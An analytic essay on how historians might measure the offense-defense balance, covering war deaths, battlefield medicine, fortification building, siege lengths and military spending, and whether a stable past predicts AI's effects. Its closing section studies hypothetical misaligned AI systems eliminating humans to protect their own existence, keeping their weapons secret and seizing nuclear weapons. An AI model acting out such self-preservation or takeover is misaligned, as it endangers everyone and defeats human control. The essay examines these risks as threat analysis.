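The critics seem right that the data are too sparse to show that the risk of a very large war has fallen. Cirillo and Taleb recall that in 1858 the historian Henry Buckle celebrated nearly forty years of peace, and that the following century was the most murderous in history. Pinker's argument is stronger for relations between particular countries. Hardly anyone thinks France and Germany are as likely to fight now as they were in 1910. But conflicts between states have become more common again. Uppsala University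 counted eight in 2025, up from two in 2023 and the most since its data begin in 1946.

For tracking the offense-defense balance, the time needed to detect a decline in war deaths matters more than the size of the decline. If it takes more than a century of extra data to confirm that large wars have become rarer, researchers can't use war deaths to detect a shift in the balance soon enough to be useful. Even a confirmed decline could have come from trade, democracy or nuclear deterrence rather than a shift in the balance.

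### Medicine and the wounded

Battle deaths have declined partly because medical care has improved. In *Dead Wrong?* (2014), Fazal argued that soldiers now survive wounds that would once have killed them, thanks to better preventive care, battlefield medicine, evacuation and body armor. Historically, about three soldiers were wounded for each one killed, but for American forces the ratio is now between 10 and 17 to one. Her Belfer Center policy brief, *Nonfatal Casualties and the Changing Costs of War*, reports that armed conflict appears to have fallen by 50 percent since 1946 if we count only the dead, but by less than 20 percent if we include the wounded.

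Better medical care can also keep conflicts from being counted as wars. Many datasets count a conflict as a war only if at least 1,000 people die in battle. At the old ratio of three wounded for each death, 1,000 deaths meant 4,000 casualties. With ten wounded for each death, the same 4,000 casualties include only about 364 deaths, so the conflict would not count as a war. Fazal acknowledged in Good Authority that the effect is smaller in poor countries, where most wars now take place.

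Unequal medical care can look like a shift in the offense-defense balance. Suppose an attacker and a defender each suffer 11,000 casualties. If the attacker has ten wounded for each death and the defender has three, the attacker loses 1,000 dead and the defender 2,750. A researcher who counted only the dead would think the attacker was fighting nearly three times as effectively as the defender.

### Why the worst wars may come in the middle

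Even perfect data on deaths would be hard to interpret if Trager and his co-authors, R. Daniel Bressler and Allan Dafoe, are right that wars are most destructive when the balance is intermediate. Their model uses a contest success function in which an attacker with arms *a* defeats a defender with arms *d* with probability:

p = ma / (ma + d)

Here *m* is the offense-defense balance, and a higher value favors offense. For an even chance of winning, the attacker needs three times the defender's arms when *m* is 1/3 and the same amount when *m* is 1.

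Extra arms raise a side's chance of winning most when neither side has an advantage. Suppose both sides start with equal arms, and the attacker adds 10 percent. If *m* is 1, its chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent. If *m* is 10, it rises only from 90.9 to 91.7 percent, because the advantage of attacking already makes it likely to win. States at war therefore build the largest forces when *m* is near 1.

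The balance also affects how long wars last. The model treats war as a series of operations, each ending in a decisive victory or a stalemate. The chance of a stalemate is 1/(*m* + 1), so the expected number of operations is (*m* + 1)/*m*, which is 11 when *m* is 0.1, two when it is 1, and 1.1 when it is 10. (The paper's formula for the cost of war inverts this fraction, but its text describes the relationship correctly.)

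Wars under a strong defense would be very long, but in the model they rarely start. Suppose there is no war when *m* is 0.1, so expected deaths are zero. The two armies have 300,000 soldiers in total when *m* is 1 and 100,000 when *m* is 10. If each operation kills 5 percent of the soldiers, expected deaths are 30,000 when *m* is 1 and 5,500 when *m* is 10. A historian who saw deaths fall from 30,000 to 5,500 might conclude that defense had become stronger, even though attack had become ten times easier.

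Napoleon's campaigns fit the pattern. He invaded Austria in 1805 with 210,000 men and Prussia in 1806 with 160,000, and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia's distances and poorer farmland favored the defender, so in 1812 he spent months preparing and assembled 685,000 men. Most of them died, deserted or were captured. But Russia eventually brought 428,000 troops into action, so its military power also explains some of the difference.

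In 16th-century Japan, siege cannons and permanent armies helped three warlords end more than a century of civil war. Easier conquest led to a long peace within Japan, as the model predicts, because no rivals were left to fight. But unification also gave one of the three, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, a huge idle army. He invaded Korea in 1592, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people.

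The model assumes that states know the balance, but they often misjudge it. Germany expected a quick victory over the Soviet Union in 1941, as Iraq did over Iran in 1980, and both ended up in long wars of attrition. High death tolls may therefore reflect leaders' mistakes about the balance more than the balance. Low death tolls are also ambiguous, because no state in the model attacks at any value of *m* if it would lose more than it gained even from a certain victory, as it might against a nuclear-armed state.

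### The size of the harm

Unlike territory and force ratios, deaths measure the size of the harm well. The Iran-Iraq War killed hundreds of thousands of people but left the border almost unchanged. The best measure of harm is usually total deaths, including civilians and, where possible, victims of famine and disease. Counting only battle deaths would leave out more than three-quarters of those who died in the Second World War.

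The record also gives a rough base rate for extreme harm. Clauset estimates a 43 percent chance of at least one war in the next century with as many battle deaths as the Second World War, assuming the risk has stayed constant since 1823. The data include only one war of that size, so the estimate depends heavily on the fitted curve.

Pinker notes that war may have become less likely while the worst possible war has become more destructive. Suppose the yearly chance of a world war falls from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, while the expected toll of such a war rises from 10 million deaths to 100 million. World war is then a quarter as likely, but expected deaths rise from 200,000 a year to 500,000. Pinker thinks it is meaningless to ask whether such a world is safer overall. For forecasting catastrophe, Cirillo and Taleb have the better argument. They answer that expected harm depends mostly on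 the extremes, so we can't say violence has declined while leaving out the worst cases.

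## Fortification and military spending

A burst of wall-building looks like evidence of a shift toward defense, because it seems natural for rulers to invest in defense when it is strong. Governments fund walls years before a war, whereas researchers can count war deaths only after the fighting. Many ramparts also still stand around towns whose financial records are lost.

But rulers also build fortifications when attackers have become strong enough to get past the old walls, which would be evidence of a shift toward offense. They may also build because they have more money or because a neighbor has frightened them, even though the offense-defense balance hasn't changed.

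### How weaker walls can raise or lower spending

Suppose that ten towns each pay 20,000 ducats for a wall that keeps out any likely attacker, or 200,000 ducats in total. Cannon then make walls less effective, raising the cost of the same protection to 60,000 ducats per town. A town without a wall loses everything it owns. A town with property worth 200,000 ducats will still pay for a wall, but one with property worth 50,000 will not, because the wall would cost more than the property it protects.

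Total spending rises to 300,000 ducats if five of the ten towns are rich but falls to 120,000 if only two are, even though walls lost the same amount of effectiveness in both cases. Because the price tripled, spending rises only if more than a third of the towns keep building, which depends on their wealth.

The poor towns might also share a fortification. If eight of them lie behind a single mountain pass, they can stay as safe as before by building one fortress there instead of eight separate fortifications. Each town then spends 7,500 ducats, and the total is 60,000 ducats instead of 160,000.

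### Cannon and bastions

Medieval town walls were tall and thin because height kept out ladders and catapult stones, and they worked well. *Conflict Technology as a Catalyst of State Formation* (Mangini and Petroff, 2022) reports that most cities that fell in this period were lost to revolts inside the walls rather than to foreign armies.

Europeans had cannon by 1326, but for a century the guns did little damage to stone. By the 1440s, better powder and longer barrels had made them effective against stone walls, though many commanders didn't realize this until the Ottoman siege of Constantinople in 1453. *Learning When to Fight* (Tchaouchev, 2025) describes how up to 70 guns fired more than 5,000 shots at land walls that no besieging army had breached in a thousand years. Several guns fired at the same point together, and the bombardment hardly paused, so the defenders couldn't make repairs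 and the city fell after 53 days.

Italian engineers settled on a defense against cannon around 1525, though historians disagree about when defense recovered. They built low, thick walls backed with earth, which absorbed cannonballs. Angled bastions projected from the walls so that guns on one bastion could fire along the face of the next, leaving attackers no shelter at the foot of the wall. Besiegers often had to surround the town and starve it out. Peifer, in *Transfer of Military and Naval Technology 1325–1650*, considers the whole change more evolutionary than revolutionary, so there is no single year at which to compare spending before and after.

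The new walls could cost a city so much that it had too little money left to defend itself. In an example Mangini and Petroff take from the historian Geoffrey Parker, Siena started building bastions in 1553 against a threat from Florence, and spent so much on them that it couldn't hire enough soldiers to defend them. It surrendered and lost its independence. Antwerp began rebuilding its walls in 1542 and was still short of money when it needed to defend itself in the 1560s. Anyone who used spending on walls to measure the strength of defense would have rated Siena highly just before its defeat.

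Mangini and Petroff digitized a map of 6,378 fortified cities in central Europe and neighboring parts of France and eastern Europe to see how building changed across the region. The table gives the new structures in the last two of the map's four periods.

| Type of fortification | 1250–1450 | 1450–1800 |
|---|---|---|
| Wooden | 614 | 59 |
| Stone | 1,982 | 122 |
| Reinforced stone | 450 | 76 |
| Bulwarks (walls backed with earth) | 60 | 56 |
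| Bastions | 5 | 377 |
| All types | 3,111 | 690 |
| All types, per year | 15.6 | 2.0 |

The number of new fortifications per year fell by a factor of about eight, so total spending on them rose only if the average one cost more than about eight times as much as before. That is possible, given how expensive bastions were, but the map doesn't include prices or maintenance. Some of the decline must also have occurred because most towns that wanted a wall had one by 1450.

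The dates are a bigger problem because the last period combines the 75 years when cannon gave attackers the advantage with the 275 years after the bastion appeared. If the balance moved toward offense in 1450 and back toward defense in 1525, as many historians believe, both shifts fall in the same column.

### Where states built

The location of the walls is more informative than their number. For each city, Mangini and Petroff divided the distance to the nearest border by the distance to the center of its state. This ratio was typically about 65 percent lower for walls built after 1450 than for earlier ones. They argue that a central government could make interior cities pay for border fortresses that protected everyone. Leagues of independent cities had trouble doing this because each member hoped the others would pay.

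If they are right, fewer walls could protect the same population, so a decline in fortification would reflect political organization and would not be evidence that defense had weakened.

Other findings from the same map also suggest that wall-building depended on more than the offense-defense balance. Before 1450, cities near limestone were slightly more likely to build in stone, so the price of materials mattered. Areas with a cannon maker were about 22 percentage points more likely than others to have walls that could resist cannon, even after adjusting for earlier stone walls, probably because rich or threatened regions bought both cannon and walls.

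Areas with these modern walls also saw more political borders disappear after 1600, as larger states absorbed smaller ones. This is probably because states built the walls on land they were fighting over. If walls were mainly a sign that conquest was hard, we might expect fewer borders to have disappeared there. France tended to capture towns with outdated walls and then strengthen them, and under Louis XIV the engineer Sébastien Le Prestre de Vauban fortified the country's expanding eastern border to a single plan. Spain added new works to Gravelines, on the Channel coast, in three building campaigns before France captured the town in the 1650s and improved its defenses again. Much of the spending on fortresses like these was by successful attackers protecting what they had taken.

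Data on longer periods are even less detailed. *Rise of the war machines* (Turchin, Hoyer and colleagues, 2021) uses Seshat, a databank of past societies, to track military technologies, including fortifications, through almost 10,000 years of preindustrial history. The strongest predictors of change were world population, the connections between regions, and enabling advances such as ironworking and horse riding. The population, territory and administrative sophistication of individual states made little difference.

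That need not contradict Mangini and Petroff's claim that bastions favored large states, because the two studies measure different things. In a record of which technologies each society had, a small state with one modern fortress looks the same as a large state with a hundred. Such a record can at best date when a type of wall appeared in a society. It can't show whether the wall could stop the siege weapons of the time, so Turchin and colleagues' work is better evidence about how military technology spreads than about whether it favored attackers or defenders.

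### The Maginot Line and the lines in Ukraine

The Maginot Line, along France's border with Germany, is the most famous modern case of heavy spending on fixed defenses. According to Tchaouchev, French officers thought German tanks would advance slowly enough for the line to give the French army time to mobilize and drive them back. An exact budget for the line would therefore be good evidence of what French leaders believed, but not of what tanks could do.

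The fall of France doesn't prove that the forts were useless, either. Germany made its main attack through the Ardennes, beyond the strongest part of the line, and the forts may have been part of the reason. If so, they had an effect by diverting the attack, even though it succeeded elsewhere.

Germany also built fortifications in the west, which helped it leave a fairly small force facing France in September 1939 while most of its army invaded Poland. Fixed defenses can free an army to attack on another front, so even spending on them isn't necessarily purely defensive, although they can't move.

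Like Louis XIV, Russia was an invader that fortified land it had captured, and its trenches and minefields helped stop Ukraine's 2023 offensive. Ukraine advanced much faster in the lightly defended Kursk region in 2024. Surprise explains some of the difference, but the two offensives are better evidence that prepared defenses can work against modern armies than any figure for Russia's spending on concrete and mines.

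Poland and the Baltic states have been fortifying their eastern borders in the 2020s. They may have concluded from the fighting in Ukraine that fortified lines work, or they may consider Russia more dangerous than they used to. Their military budgets have also grown, so they can afford more of everything. We would expect any of these three changes to raise spending on border defenses.

### Total spending and the failure of 1932

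Total military spending is even harder to interpret because it depends heavily on how well a state can tax. A state that doubles its revenue can double its army without any change in weapons. *War and the Birth of the Nation State* (Bean 1973) connects changes in the technology of war with the growth of taxation in early modern Europe. *State Capacity and Military Conflict* (Gennaioli and Voth 2012) models how the rising cost of war helped reduce Europe's hundreds of small states in 1500 to a few powerful ones by 1800.

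A real shift toward offense can raise spending on both sides. When Philip the Good, Duke of Burgundy, heard how well the Ottoman guns had performed at Constantinople, he demanded five or six hundred gunners for a planned campaign. Towns within reach of guns like his then had reason to pay for thicker walls. A shift toward defense could also raise spending if attack had previously been so easy that armies were small, as in Trager's model.

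Splitting the budget into offensive and defensive weapons would help, but governments have disagreed about which weapons are which. At the 1932 World Disarmament Conference in Geneva, delegates hoped to ban or limit the weapons most useful for attack, but the expert committees never agreed on a list. Britain and the United States, which had large battle fleets, considered submarines offensive and battleships defensive, while countries with weaker navies argued the reverse. Germany classed as offensive the weapons that the Treaty of Versailles had forbidden it to own.

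The delegates were protecting their own forces, but neutral experts would also have had trouble separating offensive weapons from defensive ones. Suppose a state spends $6 billion on tanks, $3 billion on anti-aircraft missiles and $1 billion on mines, and we count the tanks as offensive. The offensive share is 60 percent if the missiles are there to protect cities, and 90 percent if they are there to cover an advance, as Egypt's did in 1973. Even a fortress can serve both purposes. Landau, which Vauban designed near the Rhine, blocked the route into Alsace and could also supply a French army marching the other way.

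### What sieges reveal

Siege outcomes show how well fortifications held up against actual attackers, which military budgets cannot. The best siege records come from the period dominated by the methods of Vauban, who directed at least 48 sieges and wrote the century's most influential manual on conducting them.

Besiegers first surrounded the town, dug a long trench parallel to its walls, and placed guns in it to silence the fortress's guns. They then dug forward in zigzags, so defenders couldn't fire down the length of the trench, and dug second and third parallel trenches closer to the walls. Finally they brought heavy guns near the fortress ditch and battered one section of wall until it collapsed. By custom, a garrison that surrendered at this point could expect decent terms, while one that fought on risked a massacre.

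Vauban put a typical siege at 41 days, as a guide to how many supplies a fortress should store. Daly (2022), in *Sieges in the Long Eighteenth Century*, counts at least 115 sieges in the War of the Spanish Succession (1701–14). The Duke of Marlborough, the British commander, conducted 26 of them in the Low Countries, and every one ended in a negotiated surrender.

Judged by this success rate, offense had an enormous advantage. Yet France survived the war, partly because its enemies needed so much time and so many men to take its fortresses. The siege of Lille in 1708 lasted 117 days and left about 12,000 of the besiegers dead or wounded. In 1704 about 7,000 men in Landau held out for 77 days, which kept the allies from following up their victory at Blenheim that summer. Landau fell, but Clare (2010), in *Attack and Defense at the 1704 Siege of Landau*, considers this delay the most important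 result of the siege.

The length of sieges is therefore a better measure than the share that succeed. Suppose an army can campaign for 180 days a year and needs 41 days to take a fortress and 19 more to move its guns to the next one. It captures three fortresses a year and needs four years to get through a belt of twelve. If better guns shorten each siege to 11 days, it captures six a year and needs only two years. The army wins every siege in both cases, so the success rate doesn't change even though attacking has become much easier.

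Siege length is also an imperfect measure, because it varies widely even for a single fortress. Landau held out for 84 days in 1702, 35 in 1703 and 77 in 1704. Clare attributes the long defense of 1704 to a well-stocked fortress, a determined garrison, wet weather, and a besieger who started without all his heavy guns. In Spain, the French took 74 days to capture Ciudad Rodrigo in 1810, and the British retook it in 13 days in January 1812, although siege guns had hardly improved in the eighteen months between. A researcher would need to average many sieges before inferring much about technology from a change in length.

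Customs also affected how long sieges lasted. In the early 18th century, governors usually surrendered once the besiegers had made a usable breach, and sometimes earlier. Daly reports that Louis XIV mocked an officer for holding out too stubbornly at Béthune in 1710. Garrisons in the 16th and 17th centuries, and some in Spain during the Napoleonic Wars, fought on after a breach. If a custom of early surrender shortens the average siege from 50 days to 40, walls judged by siege length will look weaker than they are.

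The number of sieges is the least useful figure, because it can fall when attack gets easier. Tchaouchev collected data on 357 sieges in western and central Europe between 1443 and 1463, and found that sieges became less common after the fall of Constantinople, especially in places likely to hear the details of its fall early. He argues that once both sides knew what cannon could do, defenders were more willing to surrender without a siege. At Bamburgh Castle in northern England in 1464, the besiegers displayed their guns and threatened to behead a member of the garrison for every shot that damaged the walls.

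Other events could have contributed to the decline. For example, the main Italian powers made peace in 1454, and Italy was among the first places to get the news from Constantinople. Tchaouchev's result held when he compared places within the same state in the same year, so peace treaties are less likely to explain all of it. If he is right, the selection effect removed the easiest conquests from the record just as cannon were making conquest easier. A useful list of sieges would have to include towns that surrendered before a siege began.

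Despite these problems, siege results have a large advantage over spending because they tend to change first. Constantinople fell about 70 years before engineers settled on the bastion. In the 1740s French armies captured most of the fortresses in the Low Countries with little trouble, and military writers began to doubt that such places were worth their cost. Emperor Joseph II did not start demolishing most of the Barrier Fortresses, which protected the Austrian Netherlands from France, until 1781. Austria's alliance with France, which dated from 1756, also affected the timing. A historian watching sieges could have suspected a shift toward offense more than thirty years before one watching fortress budgets.

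Siege results are probably a better indicator of the offense-defense balance than military spending, at least for the period between the first effective cannon and the French Revolution. For earlier centuries, researchers are only now compiling basic siege statistics. In 2018, cadets and a historian at West Point, the US military academy, started a database of sieges in the Hundred Years' War because nobody had worked out how long the average siege lasted or what share failed.

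After 1792, sieges became a less representative sample of war. Daly cites a count of 713 battles between 1792 and 1815, or about 31 a year, compared with 2,659 in the previous three centuries, or about 9 a year. Armies had grown large enough to leave some troops watching a fortress while the rest marched past it. Such an army could conquer a country even if its sieges took as long as before, so siege lengths alone would not show the change.

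## Whether a stable past says anything about AI

A rough history of the offense-defense balance may be enough for an argument about AI. If gunpowder, railroads or computers had made attack vastly easier, even crude figures should show the effect. Tabarrok (2023), in *The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes*, looked for such effects and found almost none. He concluded that anyone who expects AI to upset the balance needs strong evidence.

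### Tabarrok's argument

His main evidence is the global rate of war deaths per capita from 1400 to 2013, which varies a lot from year to year but has almost no long-run trend. By his account, the rate was about the same in 1640, when people fought with swords and horses, as in 1940, when they had tanks and airstrikes. No new technology after 1650 moved it far outside its range from 1400 to 1650.

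Tabarrok found the same stability in cybersecurity. Viruses and ransomware remain a nuisance that threatens only a small part of the online economy, and no major country has gained a decisive advantage, even though the cost of computing has fallen about ten-million-fold since the 1970s. People in the 1970s would probably have predicted chaos if told that terrorists would one day carry more computing power in their pockets than IBM had ever produced. The US military's cybersecurity budget grew about 4 percent a year from 1980 to 2020, or slightly less than fivefold in total. Tabarrok considers that roughly what we would expect from the growth of the economy and of the share of it that is online.

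His last example is biology, where the cost of sequencing a human genome has fallen about a million-fold with no noticeable change in the number of biological attacks or the damage they do.

The argument is strongest as a claim about the track record of predictions. If past technologies changed the means of attack about as much as AI will, a massive shift in the balance would have done visible harm, and no such harm appeared, then people who predict a massive shift have usually been wrong. Those who predict one from AI should explain why this time is different. This reasoning holds even if deaths and hacking losses are imprecise measures of the balance. Tabarrok still expects AI to transform society as the industrial revolution did, but he doesn't expect it to let small terrorist groups destroy entire countries.

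Some later evidence supports him. *On Optimism About New Military Technologies* (Lin, 2026) attributes excessive expectations of new weapons partly to confirmation bias and to program managers who exaggerate to win funding. A commentary for RUSI, a British defense think tank, notes that easy-to-use hacking tools such as Metasploit caused similar worries in the 2000s. Attackers did use them, but defenders also used them to test their own systems.

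The newest evidence also fits a stable balance so far, though it covers only three months. In June 2026 the Five Eyes intelligence alliance warned that frontier AI could transform cyber operations within months. Software makers then issued patches at record rates, but in late September Martin (2026) reported in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that nobody had yet observed a comparable rise in attacks.

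### Were the last six centuries stable?

In a comment on Tabarrok's essay, Ben Stewart argued that technology has shifted the balance several times. He cited castles, the cannon that broke them, the machine guns and barbed wire of the First World War, and tanks. Cannon are the best example, because historians broadly agree about them. The weakest is tanks, since Germany's victories in 1940 owed so much to skill.

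Stewart thought the death data supported only a narrower conclusion, that shifts in the offense-defense balance aren't the main influence on how often or how intensely states fight. That conclusion is still useful to Tabarrok. If we mainly fear mass death, cannon's effect on the balance matters little as long as death rates stayed within their old range.

War deaths have, however, ranged from roughly 1 to 100 per 100,000 people a year, which in a population of eight billion would mean 80,000 to 8 million deaths. Tabarrok's graph uses a logarithmic scale, on which each step up multiplies the rate by ten, so a hundredfold rise looks modest. In *Thoughts on "The Offense-Defense Balance Rarely Changes"*, O'Keefe (2024) agreed that the scale makes the rate look steadier than it is, but he also thought the absence of a trend pointed to some kind of stability.

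O'Keefe's larger objection was that deaths are the wrong indicator, because the offense-defense balance depends on the particular pair of opponents and doesn't map neatly onto a global death rate. He suggested using territory instead. Russia, Canada, China and the United States now control about 30 percent of the world's land, and he was 99 percent confident that the four most powerful groups of 100,000 years ago controlled far less than 1 percent. By that indicator the long-run trend is huge, though better roads, writing and tax collection explain much of it.

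O'Keefe also pointed out that the deadliest wars had become deadlier. Death rates above 100 per 100,000 did not occur before 1600 but occurred several times a century afterwards. A reader suggested that the world wars stand out because so many countries fought at the same time. The English Civil War killed perhaps 4.5 percent of the local population but barely affected the global rate, because most of the world was not involved. O'Keefe agreed that this was a good point, and he later moved away from the claim of a rising trend because a few very large wars are too little data to establish one.

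The cybersecurity evidence has a different problem, because people choose what to expose to attack. Suppose businesses keep moving online until hackers cost them 1 percent of their online sales. With weak security they might stop at $10 billion of sales and lose $100 million, while with strong security they might reach $10 trillion and lose $100 billion. The loss rate is 1 percent in both cases, despite a massive shift toward defense. Something like this probably happened. Public-key encryption, invented in the 1970s, lets strangers exchange secrets safely, and online shopping could hardly have grown so large without it.

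### Adaptation and speed

Tabarrok's *A Theory of Equilibrium in the Offense-Defense Balance* (2024) explains why alarming forecasts so often fail. He compares them to predictions that civilization would collapse as oil ran out. Those predictions extrapolated rising prices but ignored the substitutes that high prices would encourage. Similarly, when accurate long-range rifles made it much easier to shoot at an American president, the Secret Service responded by buying an armored car and putting presidents behind glass.

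By the same logic, defensive spending limits the harm from any new weapon. If $10,000 of drones can destroy a $10 billion aircraft carrier, the navy will buy any effective protection that costs less than $10 billion. A forecast that assumes the navy does nothing therefore gives an upper bound on the harm.

A critic replied that this argument assumes its conclusion, that countermeasures stay cheap. Tabarrok accepted that defenders can face extra costs but maintained that forecasters very often overestimate them. He is probably right about most weapons. But an upper bound on harm is reassuring only if we can survive that much harm, and when a pandemic or a hostile AI system puts everyone at risk, the upper bound is everyone's death. Defenders also have to be willing to pay for countermeasures. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that optimistic results about AI and cyber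 defense assume that companies will invest in it.

Defenders also need time. One commenter on Tabarrok's first essay suggested that faster technology could favor attackers if some part of defense stays slow, though he wasn't sure he believed it. Suppose defenders take 30 days to test and install a patch, and attackers take 60 days to turn a new flaw into a working attack, so the patch arrives first. If AI makes attackers twenty times faster, but patching still takes 30 days because people have to approve each patch, the attack is ready in three days and systems are exposed to it for the next 27.

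Martin reports that Dave Chismon of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre made a similar argument in September 2026. In his view, defenders can't hand their work over to AI as freely as attackers can. A failed attack does the attacker little harm, but a faulty patch can shut down the network it was meant to protect, so a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

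Defenders have done better than this suggests in contests where AI agents attack and defend computer systems against live opponents. *Cybersecurity AI* (2025) found no statistically significant difference between how often agents broke in and how often they defended successfully while keeping their services running, though this doesn't prove the two sides were equal. The contests also leave out the long patching delays found in places such as hospitals, which other researchers give as one reason to expect AI to favor attackers.

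If adaptation takes time, a balance that is stable over centuries can still swing far enough to destroy one of the sides. O'Keefe argued that people worried about AI don't need a long-run trend toward offense, because a temporary advantage may be enough. Many states have conquered or wiped out their neighbors and had their own advance blocked only later, too late to save those neighbors. Schneier (2022), in *Existential Risk and the Fermi Paradox*, had made the related point that technology makes a society's short-term swings more severe, even if it leaves the long-term direction unchanged.

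A reader of Tabarrok's 2024 essay argued from biology that a balance survives only when the advantage shifts slowly enough for the weaker side to adapt. Foxes don't usually eat all the rabbits, because foxes starve when rabbits become scarce, and each species evolves in response to the other. But sometimes a species disappears from an area or dies out completely, as the dodo and the passenger pigeon did when human hunters gave them no time to adapt.

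One reader pointed out that complete extinction is hard to produce in predator-prey models. Another replied that real habitats are usually large and full of hiding places, and that extinctions are common in sealed jars of plants and insects.

We can't predict from these examples how fast AI will shift the balance, and people, unlike rabbits, can see a threat coming and plan for it. But foxes stop short of killing every rabbit because they need rabbits, and that restraint may be missing with AI, since an attacker that doesn't need its victims has no such reason to stop.

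### Disasters that leave no record

The historical record can also only come from a world where historians survived. If 100 worlds each went through five technological revolutions, and each revolution had a 20 percent chance of ending civilization, about 33 worlds would survive all five. Historians in all 33 could truthfully write that no technology had ever ended civilization. They could write the same if the risk had been zero, so we can't tell from our survival whether we faced a high risk or none.

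This objection is weaker than it first appears because it applies only to disasters that leave nobody to study them. A war that killed a third of humanity would have left plenty of survivors, yet O'Keefe notes that past conflicts have only barely killed 1 percent of the world's population. If disasters come in many sizes, the absence of very large ones is some evidence against even larger ones. Survivorship also explains little about the first five centuries of Tabarrok's data, because no weapon before 1945 could plausibly have killed everyone.

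This matters much more for nuclear weapons. The pseudonymous writer gwern, commenting on Tabarrok's essay, noted that the graph could never have included a full-scale nuclear war. It also doesn't reflect weapons that physicists considered feasible but states didn't build, such as bombs meant to make large areas uninhabitable. States that intend to go on living on the planet have no practical reason to build such weapons, so the absence of these weapons doesn't show that they were impossible.

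Gwern added that billions of people have lived since 1945, but perhaps fewer than ten governments could ever have built such things. Suppose ten governments had the option and each had a 5 percent chance of taking it. The chance that none would is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60 percent. A clean record is therefore more likely than not, even with a risk that few people would accept.

### What Laplace's rule gives

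We can see how much depends on the choice of indicator by turning the record into a probability. Laplace's rule of succession is a simple way of doing so. If something happened *s* times in *n* comparable cases, the rule puts the chance that it happens in the next case at:

(*s* + 1) / (*n* + 2)

The table applies the rule to five military revolutions. One column shows whether war deaths per head moved outside their previous range. The other marks a large shift wherever historians or theorists have made a good case for one, with a lenient reading of the case for tanks.

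| Revolution | Deaths left their old range | Large shift in the balance |
|---|---|---|
| Cannon | No | Yes |
| Rifles and railroads | No | No |
| Machine guns and barbed wire | No | Yes |
| Tanks and aircraft | No | Yes |
| Nuclear weapons | No | Yes |
| Chance for the next revolution | 1 in 7 (14%) | 5 in 7 (71%) |

Judging by the same five revolutions, AI is either fairly unlikely or quite likely to cause a large shift, depending on the indicator. Even the lower estimate, a 14 percent chance of a large shift toward offense, would justify a lot of preparation.

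Neither number is very reliable. If tanks did not cause a shift, the count falls from four to three and the estimate from 5 in 7 to 4 in 7. Dividing the same history into ten revolutions would lower the other estimate from 1 in 7 to 1 in 12, provided deaths still never left their range. Cannon also spread during the period used to set that range, so checking whether deaths left it could hardly have detected the effect of cannon.

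Five cases are also very few. If the true chance of a large shift were one in three, there would still be about a 13 percent chance of seeing none in five revolutions. Laplace's rule assumes that every possible rate was equally likely before we looked at the evidence, and with so few cases that assumption has a large effect on the answer.

The direction of the shift matters too. Machine guns helped defenders, and nuclear weapons made conquest harder but destruction easier. If we count only cannon and tanks as shifts toward easier conquest, the figure is 3 in 7, or 43 percent. A catastrophe would also require somebody to use the advantage and defenders to fail to stop them, so none of these percentages is the chance of a catastrophe.

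Finally, the rule depends on AI belonging to the same reference class as cannon and tanks. Tabarrok's critics mostly deny that it does, less because of how powerful AI is than because of who would be attacking and what they would want.

### Small groups

Tabarrok suggested that the balance has been stable because every attacker is also a defender. Invaders have to hold what they conquer, and hackers have to protect their own computers. A technology that makes attacks easier therefore also leaves its users more exposed to attack, so it may do little to change who holds power.

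Two commenters, Wei Dai and David Manheim, objected that Tabarrok's argument doesn't apply to biological weapons, because someone who wants to kill as many people as possible with a virus isn't defending anything. Manheim concluded that if the need to defend themselves restrained attackers in the past, we should worry more about technologies that appeal to attackers with no such need. This is a good objection because the opposite forecast follows even if Tabarrok's explanation of the past is right.

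War deaths are also weak evidence about how much harm small groups can do. Stewart pointed to improvised explosives, which are cheap but can inflict very costly damage or force others to pay for a costly defense. Another commenter noted that fast-firing guns have greatly increased the number of people one person can kill, which could be true even if the balance between states had never changed.

Falling prices with no attacks are also weak evidence. Suppose a biological technique costs $100 million and the people who would misuse it have $10,000. They still couldn't afford it if the price fell 9,000-fold, but they could if it fell 10,000-fold. There would be no attacks on record one year before the price reached that point, just as there were none thirty years before. Tabarrok acknowledged that such thresholds might exist, but said the claim would need a lot of evidence.

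The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study suggesting that attackers currently have the advantage in biosecurity and that AI may increase it. If many people could make new viruses, vaccines may not restore the balance, because the public might need hundreds of them and few people would want to take them all.

A group that doesn't fear retaliation may still hold back because its weapon could harm the group itself. *You Don't Understand the Offense-Defense Balance* (2026), an essay from the blog The Course Correct, describes a hypothetical poor country that has stockpiled a contagious pathogen but never used it, because the disease would spread back across the border. Its neighbor then builds impenetrable walls to keep out a different enemy. The walls are purely defensive, but they also keep the disease inside the neighbor's borders, which makes an attack safer for the poor country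 and removes the only thing preventing it.

### Attacks by an AI system

A misaligned AI system, one whose goals conflict with those of the people it is supposed to serve, might pursue something other than territory. Totschnig (2025), in *War or peace between humanity and artificial intelligence*, argues that researchers have neglected the possibility that such a system would try to eliminate humans because it saw them as a threat to its existence. It could do this without moving a border, so most indicators based on conquest would not detect it.

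Such a system might not need to protect itself from its own weapons either. O'Keefe gives the crude example of a weapon that poisons the atmosphere, which would force humans to spend enormous sums on sealed living spaces but might barely affect machines. States usually learn to copy one another's weapons, but an AI system might keep its inventions secret for longer or build weapons that people could not operate.

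One of O'Keefe's readers thought that wars between people were the wrong comparison, because the winner nearly always wants a livable place afterwards. The reader proposed looking at how humans have treated rainforests, buffalo and rats. O'Keefe agreed that conflicts between species might be the better model in the extreme case, but argued that the idea of attack and defense still helps with practical questions. One such question is whether people could stop an AI system from seizing control of their nuclear weapons. It involves a specific attacker, target and defense, which is how Glaser and Kaufmann wanted scholars to use the concept.

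Research on why wars start may apply to AI better than historical death rates do. In *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?*, Goldstein (2025) applies Fearon's bargaining model of war between states to humans and AI systems, and argues that they would find it unusually hard to agree on a deal that both prefer to war. They would have no past wars from which to judge their chances, and tests of AI abilities don't translate into odds of victory. States can limit a war by sparing cities or respecting a border, but an AI system may have no cities, civilians or territory of its own, so it would have little to gain from such rules.

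The most serious problem is a rapid change in power. Suppose humans and an AI system divide 100 units of resources in each of two periods, and a war would destroy a fifth of them in both. Humans have a 90 percent chance of winning a war now but only a 10 percent chance later. If they fight now, they can expect 0.9 × 80 = 72 units per period, or 144 in total. If they wait, they can get at most 100 now and 28 later, because the AI system could then expect 72 from a war. That totals 128, so humans do better by attacking now, even though both sides agree about the odds.

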